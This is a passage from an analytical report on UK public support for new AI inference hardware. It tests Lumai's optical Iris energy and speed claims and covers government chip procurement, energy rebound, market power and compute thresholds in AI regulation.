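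Conversion adds little overhead only if each converted number takes part in many multiplications. A 2-by-2 matrix needs four conversions, two in and two out, for four multiplications. The Iris design uses a matrix of up to 2,048 by 2,048, according to Lumai's *Designed for the Inference Era*. At that size, it needs 4,096 conversions for about 4.2 million multiplications, or one conversion per 1,024 multiplications. Lumai's *The Power Of Optical Compute* makes the same argument, that throughput grows with the square of the matrix's width while power grows only in proportion to the width.

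Independent research supports the principle but raises doubts about whether 2,048 is wide enough. *Optical Transformers* (2023) used simulations, checked by experiments, to estimate that large, well-engineered optical hardware could run the biggest models of the time with a hundredth of the energy. McMahon thinks an optical processor probably needs a width of more than 10,000, about five times Lumai's, to save energy or time overall. Better converters could lower that threshold. They are the right part to improve because in *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026), a study of an optical system for recognising images, the converters that turn results back into digital form used most of the energy.

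Noise limits precision. Light arrives in separate photons, and their number varies at random. If a detector receives 100 photons on average, a single count will typically be out by about 10, or 10 per cent. With 10,000 photons, it will be out by about 100, or 1 per cent. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much light. Wang and colleagues found that extra light stopped helping once the error had fallen to 0.2 per cent, equivalent to about 9 bits of precision. They suspected that imperfect focusing and light leaking between pixels caused the remaining error.

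McMahon says that any analogue computer struggles to exceed 10 bits of precision. Lumai describes the precision of Iris as equivalent to 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers, but this doesn't specify how accurately Iris measures the sums it computes. The exact sum of 2,048 products of 8-bit numbers can need 27 bits. A digital chip can keep all of them, but an optical detector loses the least significant ones. Many sums in Llama 3 70B have 8,192 terms, so Iris would have to add four separate readings, each with its own error. Models often tolerate such errors. McMahon cites a simulation in which a network with 60 optical layers was at least as accurate as an 8-bit digital version, but cautions that experiments still have to confirm such results.

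Changing the weights also takes time. A panel of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels holds about 4.2 million weights, so a model with 70 billion weights would need about 16,700 reloads for each prompt. Suppose one token's numbers pass through the panel every nanosecond and reloading takes 50 microseconds, the refresh time of the fast micromirror displays that Spall and colleagues describe. With an 8,000-token prompt, the panel would compute for 8 microseconds between reloads. Reloading alone would take 0.83 seconds, longer than the 0.56 seconds an H100 would need for all of prefill at its advertised speed. An operator could reduce the loss by using faster modulators, adding panels or processing several prompts at once. Lumai's published specifications don't include the reload time for Iris.

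Decode would be far worse, because each reload would serve only one token per user. This is why Lumai aims Iris at prefill. Mixture-of-experts models are harder even in prefill. If a model uses about 3 per cent of its weights for each token, an 8,000-token prompt gives each expert only about 250 tokens on average. In *Why Disaggregated Inference Needs Two Different Solutions*, Spall (2026) accepts that these models suit optical hardware only when the experts are large and enough requests arrive together.

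These difficulties have already affected business plans. The American company Lightmatter built an optical processor, but its *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) presents the processor as research for the future and says the company is now concentrating on connecting chips. Other optical computing startups usually guide light through channels on a flat chip, while Lumai sends it through open space, as Harold explains in *Lumai's free-space bet on optical inference*. McMahon thinks an open-space design is the most likely route to a large advantage in the near term, largely because researchers have studied it well and many of its building blocks are fairly advanced. But he expects the first successes to come in tasks whose input, unlike a chatbot's prompt, is already light, such as processing a camera's view.

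### Lumai's servers and the Lab

Lumai launched its first server, Iris Nova, on 28 April 2026 (Lumai, 2026). It called Iris the first optical system to run language models with billions of weights in real time. Iris Nova runs the versions of Llama with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, using an optical engine for the main calculations and digital chips for control and software. Lumai offered it to cloud companies and researchers for evaluation. In the announcement, Lumai claimed energy savings of "up to 90%" but gave no power readings, tokens per second or accuracy scores.

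On 3 November 2026, Lumai announced that the Lab would install Iris servers as its first optical inference platform. David Lewis, ARIA's chief science and technology officer, said that Lumai had "the most mature optical compute platform we evaluated" and that it could make inference more energy-efficient and less dependent on constrained global supply chains. ARIA had therefore evaluated other optical systems, but the announcement did not name them or explain how ARIA judged maturity. The supply-chain benefit would be partial, because Iris still needs memory, digital chips and separate hardware for decode.

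Guo said the collaboration "validates our roadmap". An agreement to test the servers shows that ARIA takes them seriously, but only the test results can validate Lumai's plans.

### Testing the figures

In its November announcement, Lumai said that Iris could cut a data centre's power consumption by 90 per cent, process data 50 times as fast and reduce the total cost of ownership to about a tenth that of GPU systems. It also said that Iris, paired with silicon chips for decode, would be at least 16 times as energy-efficient per inference as a system using only silicon.

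The 16-fold claim is the easiest to test because it specifies which part of the work, decode, stays on silicon. As with the cost of a rack, the part that stays the same limits the total gain. Even if prefill used no energy, a 16-fold gain would require prefill to account for at least 93.75 per cent of the original energy use, and a 90 per cent cut would require at least 90 per cent. Iris will use some energy, and if it made prefill 20 times as efficient, a 16-fold overall gain would require prefill to start with 98.7 per cent of the total.

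Prefill's share depends on the workload. In the earlier example of two H100s serving a 70-billion-weight model, each output token takes about ten times as much GPU time as an input token. The table uses this ratio for the first three workloads, and a separate calculation for the coding agent because its text is much longer. The table assumes ideal speeds and equal power in both phases. GPUs often draw more power in prefill, which would raise prefill's shares somewhat.

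| Workload | Input tokens | Output tokens | Prefill's share of energy | Overall gain if prefill were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a long document into a category | 8,000 | 20 | 98% | 41 times |
| Answering a question about a long document | 8,000 | 1,000 | 44% | 1.8 times |
| Average request on OpenRouter | 6,000 | 800 | 43% | 1.8 times |
| Coding agent, nothing in the cache | 142,016 | 444 | at most 88% | 8.5 times |
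| Coding agent, 90 per cent of the prompt in the cache | 142,016 | 444 | at most 53% | 2.1 times |

Lumai's figure is therefore possible for jobs with long inputs and very short outputs, such as sorting documents, screening posts for banned material or ranking search results, but not for ordinary chat. With an 8,000-token prompt, a 16-fold gain requires an answer of no more than about 53 tokens, and a tenfold gain no more than about 89.

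Coding agents have very long prompts. Lumai's *Why AI Inference Hardware Must Specialize* (2026) argues that long prompts make prefill the dominant cost, but it gives no measured split between prefill and decode. Long prompts also slow decode. For a model built like Llama 3 70B, the KV cache for 142,016 tokens takes 23 gigabytes, and an H100 needs about 7 milliseconds to read it for every new token, however many users share the GPU. Reusing the cache between an agent's turns also removes much of the prefill that Iris could speed up. Models that compress their caches spend less time on decode, so they would suit Iris better.

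Very long prompts also shift more of the arithmetic to attention, which multiplies numbers from the prompt by other numbers from the same prompt. Spall's case for optical hardware relies on weights that stay the same from one request to the next, but for attention the panel would need new contents for every user. In the Llama example, attention takes more arithmetic than multiplying by the weights once the prompt exceeds about 107,000 tokens.

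The larger figures may be for the accelerator alone rather than the whole system. Lumai's *The future of AI acceleration* lists the 90 per cent power reduction as a property of the accelerator, measured in operations per watt. Lumai gives a figure of up to 100 trillion operations a second per watt for its next servers, Iris Aura and Iris Tetra. An H100 performs about 3 trillion at its rated power, so a saving of more than 90 per cent on arithmetic alone is plausible on paper. Newer GPUs are more efficient than the H100, especially with 4-bit numbers. But a whole data centre would not save as much. In the earlier example, accelerators use 60 of a rack's 100 kilowatts, so even accelerators that needed no power would cut the total by only 60 per cent.

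The 16-fold figure could also refer to prefill alone. Or Lumai may have paired Iris with an efficient new decode chip and compared the pair with older GPUs, in which case part of the gain would come from the decode chip. In July, Spall wrote that Iris "will deliver approximately 10x less energy per inference". Lumai has not explained why the figure changed from 10 to 16. The change might reflect a different workload, a later server or a different baseline.

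The 50-fold speed claim is a target. Lumai's website describes a "roadmap from 4x to 50x the performance". The lower figure is easier to reconcile with the published design. If the engine multiplied one token's numbers by a 2,048-by-2,048 matrix every nanosecond, it would perform about 8,400 trillion operations a second, roughly four times as many as an H100. Electronic memory or buffers would have to supply 2 terabytes of input a second to sustain that rate.

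A faster prefill engine would mainly shorten the wait for the first token. Cutting prefill from 0.56 seconds to 0.01 would make little difference to a 1,000-token answer that takes another 24 seconds to write. The benefit would be much greater for a 142,016-token prompt with nothing in the cache, which would keep one H100 busy for about 23 seconds before the answer began. *LightCode* (2025) simulated moving a language model's matrix calculations to optical hardware. The simulated system used much less energy, but limits such as memory bandwidth and conversion kept it from reducing delay.

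Lumai has published even less to support its cost claim. In the earlier example of a rack that costs £105 an hour, operations cost £12, so no saving on hardware and electricity could bring the total down to £10.50. The rack would have to serve many more tokens, and decode would limit how many it could serve. If prefill took 43 per cent of the GPU time, even free prefill hardware would cut the hardware cost per request by at most 43 per cent. Spall says Iris uses components derived from high-volume communications equipment, which could keep its price down, but Lumai has not published a price.

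### Measurements that would settle the matter

The Lab could test these claims by running the same requests in two ways, once with Iris doing the prefill and once with current GPUs doing it, while keeping the same decode hardware in both cases. It would need four sets of measurements:

- Energy at the rack. The meter should cover light sources, converters, memory, host processors and the decode chips, with cooling added separately. Results for each phase would show where any saving came from.
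- Answer quality at the stated precision. The Lab should run the same model on Iris in 4-bit and 8-bit modes and on a digital system with the same number formats. Long answers and facts hidden in long texts would be better tests than short questions, because small errors have more chances to build up.
- Speed on long prompts. Tests at 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, with and without a filled cache, would show whether attention and weight loading slow Iris down. They should include a current mixture-of-experts model as well as Llama.
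- Reliability over months. Wang and colleagues had to calibrate their equipment by comparing its readings with known answers, and would have had to repeat this if it drifted. The Lab should record how often Iris needs recalibrating, how long that takes it out of service, and whether its accuracy changes as the light sources age or the room warms up.

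## From test result to government purchase

A startup whose hardware does well in the Lab still has to find a customer. The UK government tried to make that easier with its AI Hardware Plan of 8 June 2026, which has four stages: develop, demonstrate, deploy and scale. Grants help a company develop a prototype, which it then demonstrates on real workloads. Public bodies deploy the finished product in their own computers, and investors and export finance help the company scale up. The Lab is part of the demonstration stage.

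Ministers valued the plan at over £1.1 billion in public and private money, about two-thirds of it for a single supercomputer. They promised the Lab at least £20 million on top of ARIA's £50 million to test more companies' hardware and build larger systems. The larger systems would particularly help Oriole, because its optical network saves most in clusters too big for one rack. The government also wants the Lab to show new hardware to the biggest cloud companies and AI developers, which could place much larger orders than a public body.

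On 8 December the Cabinet Office raised the extra money to £25 million. It also announced £9.8 million for the AIRR Foundry, a supercomputer at Durham University where British companies can demonstrate hardware to customers and investors. The Lab has a similar purpose. The two would complement each other if the Lab tested unproven parts and the Foundry demonstrated finished products, but the Cabinet Office described them in similar terms.

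### After the change of government

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister six weeks after the plan's launch and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had written the plan and sponsored ARIA. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported the change on 21 July. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, and science and innovation went to the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office did not mention ARIA, but ARIA now names the business department as the source of the Lab's extra money, so that department is probably ARIA's new sponsor.

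Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, responded in *Changes to government science department* that science must be "in no way a junior partner" in the merged department. The Lab has particular reason to share this concern, because a department that wants British chip companies to sell more could find it awkward to fund a testbed that reports when their products do badly.

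The plan itself survived. The new ministers increased the Lab's funding, kept the £750 million supercomputer and signed the first contracts for chips.

### Looking for a first customer

Suppose a startup makes a new memory chip, and in April 2027 the Lab finds that a rack containing it serves tokens for 30 per cent less than the best commercial rack. The startup could then seek money from several public sources.

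| Route | Total available | What the startup could get | How the Lab's result would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI procurement scheme | Up to £180m, for many kinds of AI | A contract to develop and try out its technology | As evidence, in a competition that the Lab helps to lead |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £500m | Investment in return for shares | As evidence for the fund's own checks |
| Advance market commitment | £150m | Nothing now, because ministers have awarded the contracts | Too late to count |
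| Second purchase of specialised chips | £250m | An order for the supercomputer's second phase | As evidence in a bid |
| Rest of the supercomputer budget | £350m | Perhaps a sale through an established supplier | As evidence for that supplier |

The Lab's clearest formal role is in the £100 million procurement scheme, which launched on 31 August. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) names the business department and the Lab as joint leaders of a competition to make computing more efficient. Entrants can propose new hardware or software for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers that British researchers, small companies and public bodies can use for free. The scheme is open only to startups and small or medium-sized companies registered in the UK, according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*.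 Winners can receive some of the money in advance and keep the intellectual property they create.

A good result in the Lab does not guarantee a contract. The health technology publication HTN reported that Sovereign AI's staff, the government departments involved and technical experts would assess the bids. The Lab's joint leadership also creates a possible conflict of interest, since its technology partners could bid. Another startup might ask whether the Lab's staff would help to judge a bid from a company whose rack they had spent six months building.

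The first two awards came in December, when the scheme had grown to £180 million. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced £3.1 million for Arondite, a defence company, and £2 million over 18 months for Doubleword, which makes AI models cheaper to run. Doubleword aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. If its software did this on ordinary GPUs, the memory startup would lose its 30 per cent advantage unless the software also helped the new rack. The startup would need a new comparison before approaching a buyer.

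The Sovereign AI Fund could provide more money, but by buying shares in the company rather than its memory chips. The government said in June that the fund would work with ARIA and the Lab to check new technologies and prepare them for use in public computers. A measured result should carry more weight with the fund than the startup's own forecasts, but investors also have to judge the startup's management, patents and share price.

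The startup would probably have to wait for the supercomputer to get an actual order. In its *Expression of Interest* (2026), a call for organisations willing to host the machine, DSIT divided the £750 million budget into £150 million for the advance market commitment, £250 million for more specialised hardware, and £350 million for established suppliers' hardware and the data centre. DSIT expected the first phase to start work in early 2028 and the full service to start in the financial year 2029 to 2030. The £250 million is for that later phase.

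If the startup spends £1.5 million a month and gets its first payment in April 2029, it needs £36 million to get through the two years between its success in the Lab and that payment. A contract the size of Doubleword's would cover about six weeks of that spending.

DSIT also asked potential hosts how they would install, integrate and test the new chips, so the host rather than the Lab would do much of the testing to determine whether the hardware works in the supercomputer. A company that had already tested its hardware at the Lab would at least bring working control software and a list of known faults, which could save the host months.

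### How an advance market commitment works

In an advance market commitment, a buyer publishes a standard and promises, before any product has been developed, to buy products that meet it. A company can show this promise to investors when it raises money for development. If the product fails the test, the buyer doesn't have to pay.

In the best-known example, five governments, including Britain's, and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in 2009 towards pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers that met the standard could earn a subsidy if they agreed to supply the vaccine at a capped price for years. The first two to qualify already had vaccines at an advanced stage of development, so the scheme is better evidence that such a commitment can increase supply than that it can produce a new technology.

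The British government chose three companies for its chip scheme before their products were ready, whereas any manufacturer could still qualify later in the vaccine scheme. Choosing early gives the winners more certainty but relies more on officials' judgement of unfinished hardware.

The UK government said in June that the products would have to meet technical specifications agreed in advance and outperform "current state-of-the-art hardware". A usable contract has to be much more exact. It must specify the test conditions needed for any fair comparison, minimum scores for accuracy and speed, a limit on the rack's power, a price, a delivery date, a minimum period of reliable operation and an agreed tester. It must also state the date used to decide which rival hardware is "current".

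If the standard is too loose, the government may buy hardware that is worse value than an ordinary GPU. For example, a test of prefill alone could make an optical server look excellent even if the server did little to reduce the cost of a typical chatbot's answers. Officials could avoid this by testing complete requests.

A very strict standard can also fail. Few specialised chips could deliver a tenfold improvement on every workload, and none has to, because the supercomputer will combine chips that are good at different things. Companies might spend years on development and sell nothing, and investors would then trust the next government promise less.

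The date is the hardest part to get right. Suppose a contract signed in December 2026 requires a chip to produce twice as many tokens per pound as the best system then on sale. If commercial hardware keeps improving by 49 per cent a year, it will be about 1.6 times as good by February 2028, so a chip that only just meets the standard will be about 26 per cent better. If delivery slips to December 2029, the same chip will produce about 40 per cent fewer tokens per pound than commercial hardware.

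The buyer could instead compare the chip with the best system on sale shortly before delivery. That would protect taxpayers, but the company would not know in advance how good its chip had to be, and it could lose the order if Nvidia released a better product. A reasonable compromise would be to pay a basic price for meeting the original standard and a bonus for beating the newer system. The Lab could supply the up-to-date comparison.

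### Who won the contracts

The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced the winners on 6 December 2026, although DSIT had planned to award the money in the summer. Fractile, OLIX and Lumai won contracts worth £146.8 million in total, nearly all of the £150 million. Lumai will supply its Iris servers to the AIRR. DSIT's timetable implies that the three companies' hardware should be working by early 2028, when the supercomputer's first phase is due to start.

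The total does not show how much each company will receive, what performance it has promised or what happens if it delivers late. Those terms determine how much risk the government has taken. If it pays only for hardware that passes a demanding test, taxpayers could lose time but little money. Large advance payments would help the companies more but would be hard to recover from one that failed.

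The Lab had little visible influence on the choice. Neither Fractile nor OLIX has one of the Lab's four clusters. Lumai does, but it announced the plan to install Iris there only a month before it won the government contract. The Lab had published no measurements by then, so the government agreed to buy Iris before the public could see how it performed in a rack. The Lab could still help by testing Iris during 2027 and reporting any problems before the servers reach the supercomputer.

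### Should the government be doing this?

Supporters of the plan point to the gap between a working prototype and a first sale, often called the "valley of death". Chips are expensive to develop and slow to revise, so a company can run out of money before a customer is ready to rely on its product. A public order brings in revenue and gives other buyers a working installation to inspect.

This argument looks weaker for the best-known companies, such as Fractile. It received £5 million from ARIA in 2024, then raised £165 million in May 2026 and more than £500 million in November, at a valuation above £5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026). All of this happened before the government announced its order. Public money may have helped attract the private investors, but Fractile clearly had enough of them by November. The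 argument is stronger for a company like the memory startup, which makes one component and cannot show that component's value without the rest of a rack.

Critics can also use these figures to argue that the public sums are too small to matter. The three government contracts together are worth less than 30 per cent of what Fractile alone raised in November. Nvidia spent about $12.9 billion on research and development in its 2025 financial year, several times the value of the whole AI Hardware Plan. The best reply is that a fair test or a first order can be worth more to a startup than the same amount of cash, because it helps persuade other customers. This supports spending on the Lab if buyers trust its results.

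Supporters also argue that Britain depends too heavily on foreign suppliers. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful AI supercomputer when it opened in 2025, uses more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. In January 2025 the US government announced limits on exports of AI chips to most of the world. Britain was exempt, and the next administration dropped the limits a few months later, but the announcement showed that the US government was willing to ration access.

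British-designed chips would only partly solve this problem, because companies overseas would probably make the most advanced ones. The UK government acknowledges that a few places dominate leading-edge manufacturing and that small companies struggle to gain access to it. Its plan relies on partnerships with foreign factories. ARIA's Scaling Compute programme is more ambitious. It aims to cut costs without relying mainly on the most advanced factories, but none of the Lab's clusters has yet shown that this works. Owning the designs would give Britain some bargaining power and a share of the profits even if the chips were made abroad.

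It would also gain engineering jobs. The business department expects the three contracts to create 450, or one for every £326,000 spent. The government also gets the hardware, so the cost per job is a poor measure of value for money.

The objection that officials are bad at choosing technologies is more serious now that the state is both an investor and a customer. Its Sovereign AI unit bought shares in OLIX in August (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*, 2026) and in Fractile in November (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). The government then became a customer of both. A large order can raise the value of its shares in a company, which gives it a reason to favour companies it partly owns. Ministers can reply that they spread the money across three companies and that private investors backed the same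 ones, but published tests against rival hardware would be a better safeguard.

Finally, a successful company may be sold abroad. In 2024 the Japanese group SoftBank bought Graphcore, a Bristol AI chip company. A year later the American company Qualcomm agreed to buy Alphawave Semi, which led one of ARIA's original 12 projects. Because winners of the Sovereign AI procurement scheme keep their intellectual property, a foreign buyer could acquire technology that British taxpayers helped develop.

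The government has some protection, because it would receive part of the sale price of any company in which it held shares and can block takeovers that threaten national security. The unit that examines such takeovers moved in July to the business department, which helps to pay for the Lab and now also advises on whether foreign companies may buy the Lab's partners. But blocking sales too readily would make investors less willing to fund British startups. If CommonAI published the Lab's shared designs and test results, they would stay available in Britain whoever owned the companies.

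### The testbed at Argonne

The United States already has a public testbed for new AI hardware, the AI Testbed at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. It has given researchers access to machines from startups including Cerebras, SambaNova, Groq and Graphcore. Researchers apply for time on a machine and run their own scientific programs with help from Argonne's staff. The staff have also published comparisons between the new accelerators and GPUs.

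Argonne mostly takes complete systems that a company can already sell, so it can start with the supplier's own software and support. The Lab builds a rack around one unproven part, which is slower and riskier but allows companies that make only a switch or a memory chip to take part.

Argonne also has the advantage of running some of America's largest supercomputers itself, so its staff can apply what they learn from a small test system when they plan the next big machine. In Britain, CommonAI runs the tests, the business department signs the contracts and another organisation will host the supercomputer, so the Lab's findings have to pass between institutions. A simple remedy would be to require bidders for the £250 million purchase to submit results from the Lab or an equivalent independent test.

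Graphcore's experience is a reason not to expect too much from a testbed. Researchers at Argonne could use the company's machines and compare them with GPUs, but Graphcore still didn't win enough customers to stay independent.

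## What cheaper inference would mean for energy, market power and AI oversight

When the Lab was announced in February 2026, CommonAI said that efficient inference was critical to managing energy demand and reducing pressure on infrastructure, and that its collaborative model would reduce reliance on "Big Tech". It gave no figures for either claim and did not discuss how cheap inference might affect the rules governments use to oversee powerful AI. Neither CommonAI nor ARIA has widely publicised any deeper assessment of these effects.

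The Lab's influence will be small at first. If one partner's technology cut the cost of inference by 30 per cent and won 1 per cent of the world's inference, the average cost worldwide would fall by 0.3 per cent. Hardware is improving by about 49 per cent a year, so the industry makes that much progress in about three days. Most consequences of cheaper inference will therefore arrive with or without the Lab, but they still matter for a public project that aims to bring costs down faster.

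### Would efficient hardware save electricity?

New hardware will reduce total energy use only if it uses less energy per request and people do not make so many more requests, or such demanding ones, that the saving disappears.

The English economist William Stanley Jevons raised the second problem in 1865. Engineers were making coal engines more efficient, and many people expected Britain to burn less coal. Jevons called this "wholly a confusion of ideas", in a passage quoted in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024), because efficient engines made coal worth using for more purposes. Economists now call the lost part of an expected saving the rebound effect. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) gives the usual formula:

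rebound = (1 − actual percentage saving ÷ expected percentage saving) × 100%

Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million requests a day at 1 watt-hour each, and new hardware cuts this to 0.1 watt-hours.

| Growth in requests | Energy per day | Change in energy use | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the new hardware) | 100 MWh | – | – |
| None | 10 MWh | −90% | 0% |
| Threefold | 30 MWh | −70% | 22% |
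| Tenfold | 100 MWh | 0% | 100% |
| Twentyfold | 200 MWh | +100% | 211% |

Total use falls only if requests grow less than tenfold. The table assumes that the new hardware caused all the growth. If requests would have tripled anyway, the tripling isn't a rebound, and the new hardware saves 270 megawatt-hours a day compared with handling the same requests on the old hardware.

How much demand grows depends on how far the price falls. In the earlier example of a rack that costs £105 an hour, cutting the cost of power and cooling tenfold would reduce the total cost by only 21 per cent, which is unlikely to make people send ten times as many requests. Hardware that saves only energy should therefore reduce total energy use. The risk of a large rebound comes from hardware that is much cheaper to buy, which is what ARIA's cost target requires. Cluster 1 could also raise energy use without any rebound,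 if operators chose old GPUs over newer ones that use less power per token.

Studies of whole economies usually find that rebound cancels only part of the energy saving. The survey of rebound research cites one simulation with a long-run rebound of 50 per cent and an estimate of 87 per cent for Spain. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that data centres' workload grew by 340 per cent over an earlier period while their energy use rose by only 20 to 70 per cent, so energy per unit of work must have fallen by roughly 60 to 70 per cent.

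AI may be different because people keep finding more demanding uses for it. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that developers would put even very large efficiency gains into deeper reasoning and bigger deployments. *Energy Use of AI Inference*, a Microsoft study, estimates that a typical query to a large model uses 0.34 watt-hours, and that a query with 15 times as many tokens uses 4.32. On hardware ten times as efficient, the longer query would still use 0.43 watt-hours, so if such queries replaced typical ones, total consumption would rise even with the same number of requests.

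*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that halving the price of AI more than doubles the number of tokens people use. But this result comes from a simulation, so it is only as reliable as the model's assumptions about customers.

Google's AI has become more efficient while the company's total electricity use has risen. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the energy used by the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app fell 33-fold in a year, to 0.24 watt-hours, including idle machines and cooling. Yet the company's electricity demand grew by 37 per cent in 2025, after 27 per cent the year before, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). These numbers don't prove that efficiency caused the growth, because Google's total also covers search,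 video, cloud customers and training, and much of the growth might have happened anyway. In a better-matched example, Meta concluded that its electricity demand for AI kept rising because efficiency gains encouraged new uses, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025).

The worldwide pattern is similar. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But its report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* also shows that electricity use in AI-focused data centres grew by 50 per cent in 2025. If both figures applied to the same kind of work, those data centres would have done at least 15 times as much work in 2025 as in 2024. Major providers reported only three times as many active users, so the average user would have been asking for much more. This calculation is rough, because the data centres also train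 models and the mix of tasks is changing. The IEA expects electricity use in all data centres to roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, even with further efficiency gains.

### When the grid is the limit

The argument changes when an operator can't get more electricity. Suppose a data centre already uses all of its 20-megawatt connection and has customers waiting. If its hardware becomes ten times as efficient, the operator can serve ten times as many tokens from the same 20 megawatts, and has no reason to leave most of the connection unused. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* presents efficiency as a way to earn more from a fixed power supply, and advertises software that fits up to 40 per cent more GPUs into the same power budget.

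Britain has many sites in this position. About 315 data-centre projects were waiting for grid connections totalling 73 gigawatts, according to *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem. Great Britain's peak demand in 2025 was 45 gigawatts. Ofgem considers many of the projects speculative, so the queue greatly overstates future demand, but some projects face waits of up to eight years, according to techUK's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms*.

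More efficient hardware would let Britain run more AI before it builds new power lines, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce electricity use. It might not shorten the queue either. If developers can earn more from each megawatt, a place in the queue becomes more valuable and more of them may want one. Ofgem has proposed a deposit of roughly £240,000 to £710,000 per megawatt, which developers would lose if they dropped out. That would probably do more to clear the queue than better chips.

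### Who would keep the savings

CommonAI argues that shared, cheaper infrastructure lets small organisations do work that now requires the resources of a technology giant. This would reduce the giants' power only if small organisations gained more from the new hardware than the giants did. The giants can buy the hardware too, and the government wants the Lab to show it to them.

Suppose a provider charges £1 for a million tokens that cost it 40p to produce, and new hardware cuts the cost to 20p. The hardware maker could keep most of the 20p by raising its price. The provider could keep it as profit, or competition could force it to charge customers 80p. Providers have little need to cut prices while computing is scarce, because they can already sell everything they produce. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) found in September that GPU supply had "gone to zero", and the IEA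 expects a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. For now, a cost saving would probably mainly benefit companies that already have customers and can get the equipment.

Large companies can also adopt new hardware more easily. Say a large company serves 100 trillion tokens a month and a small one serves 1 trillion. Saving 20p per million tokens is worth £20 million a month to the large company and £200,000 to the small one. If adapting their software costs £3 million each, the large company recovers the money in less than five days, while the small one needs 15 months, by which time better hardware may be on sale.

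The Lab could help most by reducing that £3 million cost. If it published software that let a common serving program run on the new rack, and the small company's cost fell to £100,000, the company would break even in about two weeks. The large company would also save £2.9 million, but the saving would matter much less to it. Open interfaces would also let customers replace one supplier's part without rebuilding the rack, which would limit how much any supplier could charge. These benefits depend on CommonAI releasing its software and designs promptly to non-members, which it has not clearly promised to do.

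"Big Tech" also covers companies with opposing interests. Open racks would threaten Nvidia's profits, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among Nvidia's largest customers and would welcome cheaper alternatives. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, argues that companies with their own cloud infrastructure are best placed to profit from growing demand for AI. Open hardware could therefore weaken Nvidia while strengthening the dominant cloud companies. The £50 million that ARIA has committed to the Lab equals about an hour and a half of the largest technology companies' capital spending in 2025, which exceeded $400 billion according to the IEA.

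Small companies are more likely to benefit where cheap inference creates new markets. Marshall Choy, who works in the AI chip business, argues in SiliconANGLE's *Why AI inference must become a commodity* (2026) that organisations now ration AI and would use it far more widely if it cost less. But he also expects cheaper inference to make existing AI services more profitable. An article in Tech Policy Press recommends small models that run on a laptop or phone, which would reduce dependence on cloud companies more directly than a cheaper rack in a data centre.

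Expensive inference is also arguably better for competition. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that AI companies have high upfront costs and low costs per customer, which favours a few large firms. If more of the spending moved to inference, each customer would cost more to serve and smaller firms might have more room to compete. Hardware that made inference very cheap would again favour the firms that can afford high upfront costs.

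### Rules that count training

Governments have tried to identify potentially dangerous models by the amount of computing used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties, if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That is about a month's work for 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. A US order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold ten times higher. Training computation is easy to calculate before anyone uses the model, and the thresholds spare most developers from the rules. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that neither threshold takes account of inference.

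This leaves a gap because a model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Ord suggests as a rule of thumb that multiplying inference by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying training by five (10^0.7). A developer could train a model with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, and then multiply its inference by 10,000. By Ord's estimate, the model would perform like one trained with about 10^27 operations, which is above both thresholds.

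Price currently limits this. If an ordinary answer costs a tenth of a penny, one that uses 10,000 times as much inference costs £10, which is affordable only for important tasks. If the cost of inference fell a thousandfold, the same answer would cost 1p, and a company could offer that level of ability to everyone. Ord adds that many methods stop improving after a certain amount of inference, whatever the budget, though he expected developers to keep raising that limit.

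Expensive inference provides other safeguards that cheaper hardware would weaken. Ord observes that if a new model needs 100 times as much inference, its developer can run only 1 per cent as many copies at once, so the model affects the world more slowly. Anyone who steals such a model still has to pay to run it, and the same expense makes freely downloadable models less useful to criminals. If hardware cost a tenth as much, the same budget would pay for ten times as many copies.

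Researchers disagree about what to do with the thresholds. In Ansari's survey of the debate, Hooker calls them shortsighted, while Pistillo and colleagues defend them as a practical tool if regulators also test models and monitor them after release. Ansari would keep them as a first screen. Ord objects to adding inference to the threshold because a model's status would then depend on how each customer used it. A developer can count the operations in a training run, but it can't know in advance how much computation each customer will use for inference.

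Regulators could instead watch the companies that run models. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests that heavy inference may force users onto cloud services, which could then check who their customers are. Checking inference customers is harder than checking who rents a cluster for a training run, because inference consists of a huge number of small requests, and inspecting them raises privacy concerns. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference and found that 15 could use technology already in commercial use, but none was adequate against a well-resourced state running the model itself.

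### Older and unusual chips

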